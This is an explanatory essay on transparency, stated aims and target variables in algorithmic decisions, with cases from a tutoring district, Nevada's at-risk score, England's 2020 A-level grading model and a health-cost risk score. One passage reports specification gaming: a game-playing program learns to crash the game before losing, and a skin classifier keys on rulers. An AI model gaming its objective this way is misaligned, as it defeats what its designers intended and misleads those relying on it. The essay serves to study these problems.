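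For this reader, the length of the formula matters more than where it came from. Some predictive models are short points tables, which a parent can use as easily as one written by a committee. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) report in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that choosing a model people can follow often reduces accuracy only a little, though the amount varies. A benefits regulation with forty exceptions, by contrast, may be too hard to follow without a lawyer. A parent should therefore ask for a short formula, whether people or a computer set the weights. She may still want to know why those factors count, and the lack of such an explanation is one of patients' complaints about the score that allocates livers in the UK.

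### The court and the auditor

A judge who hears one family's appeal can do more with a rule than with a model. If a clerk recorded fourteen absences for a pupil who had sixteen, the pupil lost 2 points, and the judge can order the district to restore them. She can also have the district correct a model's inputs and run it again, but she can't decide that 0.57 was the wrong score for this pupil, because a 57 percent chance of repeating the year is consistent with the pupil either repeating it or not.

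An objective has an advantage for an auditor reviewing thousands of pupils, because it commits the district to something she can measure. If the model's target is whether a pupil repeats a year, she can check whether its scores match what happened and whether another target would have changed who got help. With the points system, she can check whether staff followed the table and whom it favoured, but she has to choose an outcome herself to judge whether it works. If the vendor withholds the training data, the objective loses its advantage and she would be better off with the table.

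### The legislature

Legislators who read a rule can see who comes first, and they can change the order by amending a line. They can't see from the text what the order will do for anyone. An objective tells them the aim but not who comes first. (Stating the aim may also cost legislators votes, which is one reason they sometimes prefer not to.)

Nevada's law combines a rule with an objective. According to The Nevada Independent, a 2023 bill defined at-risk pupils as the 20% of pupils most in need of extra help to graduate, and left the State Board of Education to choose how to measure that need. The Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Definition History* gives the figures for the old and new definitions.

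| | Lunch eligibility, fiscal year 2022 | Graduation score, fiscal year 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pupils counted as at risk | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Extra money for each | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

The number of eligible pupils fell by nearly three quarters, and some of the anger at the secret algorithm was about this fall. Any legislator could have predicted the fall from the word "quintile" in the bill, but which pupils would make up that fifth was secret. *Finally, A Review of At-Risk*, by the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, criticizes the score for excluding homeless pupils, as well as girls with exactly the same risk factors as boys who qualified. WestEd's *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (2025) describes the score as more precise than traditional measures of need and closely aligned with them, although its yearly changes make it hard for schools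 to budget. Lunch eligibility had already become a poor guide to need, since more than 80 percent of Nevada's pupils qualified.

Legislators could have asked for a trial run on current pupils before they voted, since reading the bill or the objective would not have settled that argument. The Nevada Department of Education has published results of this sort for the score in use. The score classifies 46 percent of Black pupils as at risk, compared with 9 percent of white pupils and 4 percent of Asian pupils, and 24 percent of boys compared with 17 percent of girls. These numbers are an example of prospective value transparency, and the state could release them without revealing anything about how the model works. They give legislators specific differences to ask about, though they don't establish that the score is unfair, because the groups may also differ in graduation rates. A points system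 needs a trial run just as much, since few people can guess from a list of weights how many boys will qualify.

### Effects that a published objective does not reveal

A trial run reveals only what somebody thinks to test. Nyrup's main argument against relying on published aims concerns specification gaming, in which a machine-learning system satisfies its formal objective in a way its designers would not have wanted. In one case, a program for playing computer games learned to crash the game just before losing. In another, a system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more likely to have been photographed next to a ruler. Its objective, to tell malignant lesions from harmless ones, was exactly what doctors wanted, but they could not have learned from reading it that the system associated rulers with malignancy.

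The tutoring district could have the same problem. Suppose its schools always meet with parents in May before making a pupil repeat the year. A model trained on complete records would rely heavily on those meetings and appear very accurate. But when the district chooses pupils in September, no meetings have taken place, so the scores would be nearly useless.

That failure is at least easy to notice once the model is in use. Nyrup is also concerned about subtler cases, where a system follows one plausible reading of a goal and nobody realises there were others. If the district's software is set to prevent as many repeated years as possible, it may select pupils one or two marks short of passing, when some board members had meant the pupils furthest behind. The board could publish its objective and all its reasons for choosing it, and its members still wouldn't learn that the software was using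 only one of the possible readings.

Kleinberg and colleagues would reply that a finished model can't do "literally anything", because it follows from the outcome, the inputs and the data. They add that anyone with access to the model can simulate its decisions, so its decisions need never be a surprise. The first point is right, but it doesn't mean people will foresee the result. The designers of the skin system had the outcome, the inputs and the data, yet didn't foresee that it would rely on rulers. Simulation would have revealed this quickly, but only to someone who thought to test pictures with and without a ruler.

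Rules also have unforeseen effects, but a rule is less likely to exploit a quirk its authors overlooked, because no software has searched thousands of possible rules for the one that scores best. The risk is also smaller for simple models, since a model with four inputs has far fewer odd solutions available than one with four hundred.

### Secrecy by choice

Complexity is only part of the problem, since organisations also withhold things that people could easily understand. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg analyse this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has its own interests and is hard to supervise. A public agency is the public's agent because it uses power that the public delegated to it. Cofone and Strandburg extend the idea to private employers, lenders and landlords because laws, such as those against discrimination,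 give them duties to the public. For this argument, it is enough that a bank has legal duties and that outsiders can't see whether it fulfils them, even though its shareholders might object that the bank is their agent.

An agent can serve its own interests when it designs the system. It may save effort where nobody will notice, or work hardest on the mistakes that bring complaints. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, for which between 99.4 and 99.9 percent of predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. They argue that police departments would complain about a crime the program missed, whereas the people it wrongly flagged had no say. The agent can also serve itself by refusing to release the information that would expose such choices. It will seldom admit this reason, and is more likely to warn that people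 would game the system or that competitors would copy it. An honest agent might give the same warnings, so somebody has to check whether they are justified.

Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as strategic behaviour that gets people a benefit they don't deserve. Releasing a piece of information seriously increases it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The proxy is loose enough to leave room for manipulation.
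2. The information concerns something that people can change.
3. The change is worth its cost to them.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more deserving.

Most of what the tutoring district might publish fails at least one condition. No family can alter the target variable or the training data. A parent who learns that low income earns 2 points is unlikely to take a pay cut to get them. The maths test is a real concern, because a pupil who wants a tutor could fail it on purpose and would lose little if the marks count for nothing else. The district could deal with that by waiting until after the test to publish the weights, and it would have no reason to hide anything else.

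A close proxy is usually hard to game, since faking it takes about as much effort as having the real quality. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. Hardly anyone will fake five years of volunteering at ten hours a week to get the job. Many people will do a single ten-hour stint, but that is a poor proxy even if nobody games it. Some accurate proxies are still easy to game. Police who know where a gang meets can identify its members accurately, but only until the gang finds out and moves. Accuracy that an agency measured while its criteria were secret is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody yet had a reason to fake anything. Cofone and Strandburg also accept that secrecy is sometimes best for a proxy of middling quality, if a better one would cost too much.

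They are similarly sceptical about trade secrets. Secrecy is supposed to let developers recover their investment, but if a government built the model itself or paid a company to build it, the public has already paid for it. A product sold to many customers, such as Infinite Campus's score, is a better candidate for protection. But competitors tend to uncover ordinary trade secrets over time by buying a product and taking it apart. They can't do this with a model that produces only scattered decisions about individuals, so the secret may last far longer than the investment justifies. Buyers also find it hard to judge the quality of such a model even after using it, so secrecy can protect a bad one.

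Cofone and Strandburg propose using a system's error profile, the pattern of its mistakes by type and by group, to decide when to press for more information. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person and false if it is wrong from society's point of view. A false positive is then a tutor for a pupil who didn't need one, and a false negative is no tutor for a pupil who did. Suppose the district runs its model for a year before hiring any tutors, then compares the 100 names with what happened, separating recent arrivals in the district from other pupils.

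| | Settled pupils | Recent arrivals | All pupils |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen, repeated the year | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Chosen, did not repeat (false positive) | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Not chosen, repeated the year (false negative) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Not chosen, did not repeat | 595 | 245 | 840 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The model was wrong about only 10 percent of all pupils, but it missed 40 of the 50 recent arrivals who went on to repeat the year, compared with 20 of the 70 settled pupils who did. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as missing records from previous schools. Cofone and Strandburg would treat it as a warning sign and make the district explain it. If the district answers that it never paid anyone to request the old records, the board can decide whether the saving was worth the errors.

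An error profile treats the recorded outcome as the truth, which is the weakness Nyrup identified. It also gets harder to calculate once tutoring starts, because a tutored pupil who passes could be a false positive or a pupil the tutoring helped. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the public already has reason to worry if an agency can't estimate its errors at all, and that the agency can still report how its decisions vary across groups.

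One proposal is to release information in stages. The first release covers information that nobody can game or usefully copy, such as the objective, the data sources, the error profile and the share of each group that benefits. If the agency can't explain what this information reveals, it has to release more. Sensitive details can go to an auditor, a regulator or a court. A court can let lawyers and experts see them under an order not to pass them on. These intermediaries are also agents with their own incentives, and an auditor paid by the vendor may not examine the system closely.

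In the tutoring district, a parent needs her child's recorded data and a formula short enough to apply to them. The auditor needs the training data and a stated target, and the board needs the aim and a trial run showing who would get a tutor. The district could meet most of these needs by training a model on a published target, restricting it to a few whole-number weights, and printing the result as a points table. It would lose some accuracy and would have to decide how often to print a new table.

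## Whether a policy's aim should be stated at all

A district can publish its model's target only if its board has agreed on one. Suppose three board members support tutoring because repeated years cost money, and two because they think the district owes most to the children furthest behind. All five might vote for the same points table, since low marks and frequent absences matter on either view. But they could disagree over a formula for the target, because the three who care about cost would want tutors for pupils who will pass with a little help, while the other two would want them for pupils who may fail even with a tutor.

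### Agreement on measures without agreement on aims

Most work on explaining machine learning treats it as a technical problem of seeing inside a black box. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges*, point to a political difficulty. Users have to specify the quantity that the software optimises, so policymakers who must explain a system also have to be explicit about their values and about trade-offs that had been obscure. Diane Coyle, an economist, developed the point in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, which dwells on what a government might lose by being explicit. Taken together, the two pieces suggest this argument:

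1. Software that optimises needs a precise statement of what to maximise.
2. Many policies exist because people who wanted different outcomes agreed on the same measures.
3. Writing down the objective makes those people choose between the outcomes, or at least fix a weight for each.
4. This reopens a dispute that they had managed to avoid, and they may fail to settle it.

If all four premises hold, automating a policy can destroy a compromise that was working. Coyle is less stark, granting that openness about objectives might eventually be healthy for democracy, but she thinks compromises work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions".

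In one of her examples, a judge who thinks prison is for punishment and a judge who thinks it is for rehabilitation may both accept a sentencing guideline of, say, two years for a certain kind of burglary. Software that chose sentences to minimise reoffending would give a burglar six months if that were enough to reform him, and the first judge would object. If the software instead matched sentences to the seriousness of the crime, he would get two years even if six months would have reformed him, and the second judge would object.

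Her other example is emergency lending to businesses during the pandemic. Officials can write eligibility criteria without deciding whether the money should go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. To use an optimiser, they have to choose an objective, such as saving jobs, maximising repayments or weighting the two equally.

Even equal weights can favor one goal over another, depending on how each is scaled. In an invented example, a loan scheme has two applicants but money for only one loan. Firm X has 40 staff and a 50 percent chance of repaying, and firm Y has 8 staff and a 95 percent chance. Officials give jobs and repayments a weight of one half each, but they have to put the two on a common scale before adding them. If they count staff as a share of 40, the size of the largest applicant, X scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and Y scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5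 × 0.95 = 0.575, so X gets the loan. If they count staff as a share of 100, the largest size the scheme allows, X scores 0.45 and Y scores 0.515, so Y gets it.

People can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. The law professor Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of endangered species, which some people want the law to protect because humans have duties to nature, some because species keep ecosystems stable, and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Similarly, people can agree that claimants must show "disability", as the rules define it, to receive social security benefits, without having a theory of which disabled people deserve what.

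Sunstein thought such agreements suited courts especially well. Judges sit in groups, decide many cases in little time, and must keep working with colleagues whose deepest beliefs they may reject. He also quoted Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice who had earlier helped write the federal sentencing guidelines. Breyer said the Sentencing Commission relied on past practice because it couldn't work out a rational scheme when good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He invited doubters to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and compare their lists with their friends' lists.

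Sunstein limited this praise to some institutions. He accepted that abstract principles have a large and proper role in democratic politics, so a legislature may owe the public a fuller theory of its decisions than a panel of judges does.

### The A-level grades of 2020

A-levels are the exams that most English school-leavers take to get into university. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19, which left about 275,000 students needing grades for 718,276 A-level entries. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, tried to provide those grades.

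In each subject, teachers ranked their students and estimated the grade each would most likely have achieved. Ofqual wanted the rankings because research had found that teachers were fairly good at ranking students but optimistic about their grades. In earlier studies, about a third of estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low. The 2020 estimates would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 percent to 13.9 percent in one year.

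In April and May, before schools submitted these estimates, Ofqual had tested several statistical models on data from earlier years. It chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting particular groups, such as disabled students, though it also considered how easy each model was to run and explain. The model started from the grades of a school's previous students in the subject. It adjusted these if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than those students had, and so predicted how many of each grade the school should get. It then assigned those grades from the top of the teachers' ranking down.

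An invented school with 20 chemistry students, whose earlier results match those of previous years, shows the effect.

| Grade | Share in past years | Grades from the model | Grades from the teachers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A* | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 25% | 5 | 6 |
| C | 35% | 7 | 7 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 10% | 2 | 1 |

Seven of the 20 students get one grade lower than their teachers estimated. The best student loses an A* because nobody at the school got one in the years the model used. Her own work affects her grade only through her place in the ranking and her small contribution to the group's earlier results.

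This method doesn't work for a class of four, because the grades of the last four students are a poor guide to those of the next four. If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject across the current entry and past data, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades. Ofqual thought that no statistical model could predict grades reliably for such small groups. It also recognised that this would make results much higher in some subjects, because the teachers' grades were optimistic. Small classes are common in affluent private schools, and Coyle notes that those schools escaped the downgrading.

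Elsewhere the model lowered almost 40 percent of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade, or roughly 280,000 results, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) emphasised instead that 96.4 percent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Both figures can be right, because most of the reductions were by a single grade, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade. The other 3.6 percent comes to about 26,000 A-level results.

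After several days of protest, the government abandoned the model. A notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to 17 August. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used broadly similar methods.

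### Which aim won

Ofqual had published its aims and consulted on them, and 89 percent of respondents agreed. It wanted to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved, to use one approach for as many of them as possible, and to protect them from systematic advantage or disadvantage. Exam boards also had to be able to carry out the method on time, and it had to be easy to explain where possible. On 31 March, the education secretary told Ofqual to keep the national distribution of grades similar to previous years as far as possible, but this was not among the aims Ofqual published.

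The education secretary told Parliament on 23 March that grades would follow a similar pattern to other years, so Coyle isn't quite right that nobody had publicly stated the aim of preventing grade inflation. But students could not have learned from the published aims that this one would take priority if it conflicted with their own claim to the right grade. Ofqual foresaw conflicts and promised to look for the best balance, and the only aim it openly ranked below the others was ease of explanation. According to its report on the results, Ofqual recognised that grades that were too low would do students far more harm than grades that were too high. This was a reason to be generous, but Ofqual decided to hold overall results broadly steady and be lenient where it could.

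An email released under freedom of information law warned that the method would judge students on their schools' past attainment and disadvantage schools that were improving (John Dickens, *Schools Week*, 2021). Ofqual had considered projecting schools' improvement forward but decided against it. Only 0.8 percent of schools had beaten the national average change in GCSE results (the exams at 16) in both 2015 and 2016, so past improvement was a poor guide to the future. That is a good reason if the aim is accurate prediction across the country, but it doesn't help a student at one of the schools that had improved.

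Ofqual also reported finding no evidence that the process had introduced bias. When choosing a model, it compared the gaps between groups with those of previous years, so a model that reproduced every existing inequality would have passed.

Coyle presents the case as an example of how badly algorithms work without well-defined goals. It shows that a model forces a choice between aims that people had been able to pursue together, but it is weaker evidence that automation destroyed a workable compromise. In a normal year, students' exam papers let the boards keep national results fairly steady and still give an A* to an outstanding student at a school that has never had one. Once the government cancelled the exams, any method would have sacrificed something. The teachers' grades favoured students with generous teachers and disadvantaged students from the year before who were competing for the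 same places. Coyle also suggests that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if the aim had been public, which is a reason for stating aims.

### Compromises have losers too

The people who make a compromise are often not the people it disadvantages. On many American housing voucher lists, homelessness earns fewer points than age or disability, and few people living on the street had a say in that. Leaving the aim unstated makes it harder for them to challenge their place on the list, because they can't show that the list fails a purpose nobody has stated.

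Some scholars, including Kleinberg and colleagues, welcome algorithms because they expose trade-offs. Coyle replies that it is naive to expect exposing trade-offs to resolve conflicts where people distrust the police or the welfare office, and that governments should make their institutions trustworthy first. She is probably right that openness won't produce agreement, but an agency is unlikely to gain the trust of people who distrust it by declining to state its aims.

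Annabel Manley, in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (2020), takes the opposite view to Coyle's on how explicit an agency should be, recommending that organisations state and justify both the objective and how much each kind of error matters. Her example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed with the University of Cambridge. Its designers decided that releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent offence is a worse error than detaining someone who would not have reoffended, so the tool makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. Because this ratio is explicit, people who disagree with it know what they are disputing.

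Another reply to Coyle and Weller is that an objective can include the terms of a compromise as constraints. Coyle gives the example of bail software that predicts reoffending but has to release equal proportions of different groups. She objects that the problem isn't how to write the code. That is true, since somebody still has to agree on the proportions, but constraints can preserve a compromise that a weighted sum would break.

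Suppose the tutoring district has 100 places and two groups of 100 pupils each. Tutoring a pupil from the first group, who are close to passing, scores 0.3 for preventing repeated years and 0.2 for helping those in need. For the second group, who are far behind, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4. If w is the weight on preventing repeated years and 1 − w the weight on need, then:

value of a place for a pupil close to passing = 0.3w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.1w

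value of a place for a pupil far behind = 0.1w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 − 0.3w

The two groups of pupils have equal priority when w is 0.5. At 0.51, all 100 places go to the pupils close to passing, and at 0.49, they all go to the pupils far behind. Five board members bargaining over a list would be much more likely to split the places. They can also get a split from the software if they agree to guarantee each group 50 places, which doesn't require them to settle whose aim is right.

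The board can also avoid setting an objective. Only software that optimises needs one, although Coyle writes that automating a decision requires an objective. Once a loan scheme has precise criteria, a programmer can code them without knowing what they are for. Even a points system, which ranks every applicant, doesn't need an agreed aim, because each member of a committee can vote for the weights for a different reason. The public can also debate the weights, as happened with the American system for allocating donated lungs.

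An objective can be an incompletely theorised agreement. One board member might want to minimise repeated years to save money, another because repeating a year humiliates children, and a third because the state publishes the figures. All three could accept the same target variable despite their different ultimate aims. Sunstein says that "low-level" and "high" are relative terms, and a target variable is quite low compared with those aims. A model could also be trained to imitate past sentences, which would need no theory of punishment. It would rely on past practice, as the Sentencing Commission did, but would copy whatever was wrong with those sentences.

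Coyle and Weller's argument is therefore strongest where people have agreed only on a phrase. Sunstein notes that legislators often settle on a word such as "reasonable" and leave its meaning to officials who took no part in the agreement. The district's promise to help "struggling" pupils uses such a word. Every faction on the board gets some of what it wants as long as counsellors interpret the word, but that would end if a single model applied one definition.

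### What American parents consider fair

Parents might resist automation if it upsets compromises that people value. Johnson and Zhang tested parents' views in the 2025 study that supplied the tutoring example. In November 2021 they surveyed 5,606 people from a panel recruited to represent the US population. Their main results concern the 4,378 who were or had been parents of school-age children.

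Each person read about a district that could afford tutors for only 15 percent of the pupils who had fallen behind. The survey randomly varied how the district currently chose pupils: by counsellors' judgement, requests from parents, a cut-off based on test scores and family income, or a lottery with better odds for pupils in need. The district was considering switching to a predictive model. All the methods took account of school performance and family finances, so that people would compare the procedures and not the information.

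Of the parents who compared the model with the lottery, 81 percent thought the model was fairer. The figure was 61 percent against the cut-off, and 54 to 56 percent against counsellors' judgement and parents' requests. Most of these preferences were weak. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant that the model was definitely fairer, the average was 3.57 against the lottery and 3.07 to 3.17 against the other methods.

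The averages also hide large differences among parents over requests. The model was considered fairer than requests by 70 percent of parents with a college degree and 40 percent of those with no more than a high school education, and by 62 percent of liberals and 32 percent of conservatives. Views on counsellors also differed by education but not by politics, and there were few consistent differences by race. Johnson and Zhang had expected less advantaged parents to prefer the model, since earlier research suggests that schools respond more readily to requests from better-off families, but they found the reverse.

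Johnson and Zhang classified 422 of the parents' written explanations by hand and used a language model for the rest. Nearly everyone wanted tutors to go to the pupils who needed them most, which is why the lottery did so badly, but they disagreed about who could identify those pupils. Supporters of the model liked that it involved no personal knowledge of the child, while supporters of counsellors and requests objected to it for the same reason.

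The explanations also bear on Coyle and Weller's argument, although the survey wasn't designed to test it. The description named the model's target, a repeated year, and many parents still supported the model. One preferred it because a lottery might miss a pupil who really needed help. Another thought it would select "the students most likely to benefit". It would not, because it predicted failure rather than the effect of a tutor. The two parents wanted different things but endorsed the same model. Stating a target evidently doesn't always start an argument about aims, perhaps because people assume the target serves their own aims.

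After giving their first opinion, everyone read that the model had no records from the previous schools of pupils who moved often, many of them from poorer families, so it wrongly rated them as low need and never recommended them for a tutor. Before reading this, 63 percent of parents had called the model fairer. Afterwards, 43 percent said the district should use it. The two figures are not directly comparable, since someone can think a method fairer and still not want it. Of those who had first called the model fairer, 37 percent now recommended against it. Parents with no more than a high school education were about 10 percentage points more likely to turn against it than college graduates, and parents with incomes under $30,000 were about 8 points more likely to do so than those with incomes over $100,000. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly.

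This probably overstates how much support a real model would lose over such a fault. The update came immediately before the question and left out the faults of the other methods. A parent who had also read that counsellors overlook quiet children might have continued to support the model.

A survey like this can show a district which methods people are likely to accept and who is likely to object. Sociologists call a method legitimate if people accept it, but in the philosopher's sense it is legitimate only if whoever imposes it has the right to do so, which fairness ratings can't establish. The ratings also don't show whether a method's effects are fair. Poorer parents may favour requests because they don't realise that better-off parents make more of them, or because they value being able to ask, whatever the result. The survey doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

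People can also withdraw their approval once they see the results. Ofqual's consultation found 89 percent support for its aims and 54 percent support for relying more on statistics than on teachers' grades, yet the model lasted only a few days after students received their results. Respondents had approved a description before seeing the particular grades that people later protested. The tutoring district would learn more by showing parents a trial run, including which kinds of pupil would miss out, and asking them again after the first year.

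## The gap between the stated goal and the measured target

Even if the tutoring district's board agrees on a goal, publishes it and keeps the parents' support, it still has to choose a target variable from the data already recorded. That variable can fail to match the goal in at least five ways.

- It can measure something else. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, counts people as reoffending if police arrest them again within two years. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that this includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest.
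- It can measure the right thing less accurately for some groups. A reading test in English works for most pupils but underrates a girl who arrived from Guatemala last spring and reads well in Spanish.
- It can leave out an aim. If the board wants pupils to pass and also to be happy at school, a target that records only repeated years does nothing for the second aim.
- It can stop too early. The UK's score for allocating livers counts only the first five years after a transplant, so the decades that a young patient might gain beyond that add nothing.
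- It can predict an outcome when the decision depends on the effect of acting. A fire service may have a perfect list of the buildings most likely to burn and still send its inspectors to places that no inspection could make safer.

### How a goal becomes a column of data

Passi and Barocas use the term "problem formulation" for turning a goal into a question that data scientists can answer with a model. One of them spent six months in 2017 with the data scientists at a large American e-commerce company. Their main case is a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

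The team wanted to know who would make a good customer, and it first defined a good lead as someone the dealer would agree to finance. But few dealers told CarCorp which people they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect approvals. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and these came as ranges, such as 476 to 525. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan, so the team tried to predict whose score was above 500.

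The company's models did little better than chance on people with scores from 476 to 525, and it halted the project. A business analyst blamed the difficulty of distinguishing one low score from another, which nobody had been concerned about at the start.

Each step was sensible, but errors build up along a chain of proxies. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between quality and a dealer's willingness to lend, 0.8 between that willingness and the dealer's recorded decisions, and 0.8 between those decisions and credit scores. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlation between quality and credit scores is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

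At the one company Passi and Barocas studied, people seldom discussed values openly when deciding what to predict, and their decisions depended heavily on what data they had. A statute may narrow a public agency's choices, but the agency also has to work with the data it has. The choice of target can also be an opportunity, since an employer may find another target that serves the business just as well and leads it to reject fewer women.

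### Checking a measure against the idea behind it

Psychologists and education researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. They call these things constructs and ask whether a measure has construct validity, meaning roughly that it captures the construct and is useful for the purpose. Jacobs and Wallach apply this approach to algorithms.

The simplest model of measurement error treats each measurement as the true value plus an error. Taking more measurements solves the problem if the errors are random and average out to zero, but not if they skew in one direction for a particular group. On dating websites, for example, men exaggerate their height more often than women and by more, so averaging ten thousand profiles would still overstate the height difference between the sexes.

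A measure should also be reliable, which means that it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score was calculated from his pupils' test results. His score rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, which was probably more than his teaching had improved.

They then divide validity into seven aspects. The table applies these to the district's use of repeated years as a measure of who is struggling.

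| Aspect | What it asks | In the tutoring district |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Do most pupils who repeat the year have low marks? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | What about pupils who pass but can barely read? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Do repeaters also do badly on a common reading test? |
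| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Do some schools hold pupils back for bad behaviour? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts outside the measure? | Do repeaters get worse exam results later? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people know about the subject? | Do fewer pupils repeat where teaching is better? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Do schools change whom they hold back? |

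Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, not a test that a measure passes or fails. Agreement between measures can also be falsely reassuring when they share a fault. COMPAS, for example, would probably agree well with other risk scores that also rely on arrests.

### Health costs and health needs

The best-known case of a mistaken target comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. These programmes have too few places, so many use commercial software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the risk scores from one widely used product with evidence of how ill the patients were.

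The product predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a reasonable first guess at need, since sick people's care tends to cost more, and hospitals already have the figures. Liu and colleagues don't think the choice was naive. Much of the data in American healthcare exists because hospitals have to bill insurers, so the most complete patient records a developer can find are usually payment records.

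But cost also depends on whether people can get care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees a specialist every month and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't get an appointment and costs $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher. Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern by race. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

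An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The fault was in using cost as the target. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that replacing it with a more direct measure of medical need made the selection more accurate and more equal.

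Researchers have since used the case to develop general checks. In 2022, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* included a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* (2025) tests a tool for choosing among targets before anyone trains a full model. The test used records from only 1,024 patients to compare total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) looks at the inputs. An input can improve a prediction of cost while making the choice of patients worse. Distance from a clinic, for example, may help to predict costs because people who live far away go less often, but a model that uses it will rank those people lower than people nearby with the same illness.

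The exact numbers may not carry over to other hospitals. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that they come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that Obermeyer and colleagues stated themselves. But the cause of the bias would affect any model that predicts spending where some groups have less access to care.

Researchers disagree about whether a standard validity check would have caught the problem with using cost to measure patients' need for care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that it would have approved cost, which is a reliable and well-measured sign of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach think several checks would have revealed the problem, because only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average, and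 because patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly ill. They seem right if the hospital has written down that it wants to measure need. If it has written down "expected use of care", or nothing, cost would pass the check.

### Testing for the wrong prediction

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted software to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud is hard to establish because it depends on the claimant's intent, so the department instead used any inaccuracy in the claim as the outcome, including honest mistakes. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, uses this case to introduce a statistical test of whether a score predicts something it shouldn't.

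The analyst first chooses one or more permissible outcomes, which are acceptable stand-ins for the goal, and an impermissible one, such as race. She then uses a sample of people set aside for this purpose to recalibrate the score separately for each outcome, so that it gives the best probability it can. Next she calculates how wrong each probability was for each person. One common measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If the recalibrated score gives a woman who passed her bar exam a 90 percent chance of passing and a 55 percent chance of being female, the losses are 0.11 and 0.60, so it predicted her exam result better than her sex. The score passes if, across everyone, it predicts the impermissible outcome worse than the permissible ones by more than chance would explain.

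Coston applied this test to a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will get above-median marks in their first year. The permissible outcomes were first-year marks, final marks and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7 percent of people and better than all three for only 2.4 percent. It failed the test for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent.

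The failure on race is partly due to the racial makeup of the data. About 93 percent of these students are white, so even an uninformative score would, after recalibration, give everyone a 93 percent chance of being white. Its average log loss would be about 0.25, compared with 0.69 for an outcome that half the people have, so it would probably fail too. Coston also trained a model to conceal race. That model's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, but it still failed, which fits this explanation.

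Another of Coston's figures is more worrying because it doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. Given a random white student and a random non-white student, the original model scores the white student higher 89 percent of the time. Given a random student with above-median first-year marks and another with below-median marks, it scores the student with better marks higher only 63 percent of the time, even though it is supposed to predict first-year marks.

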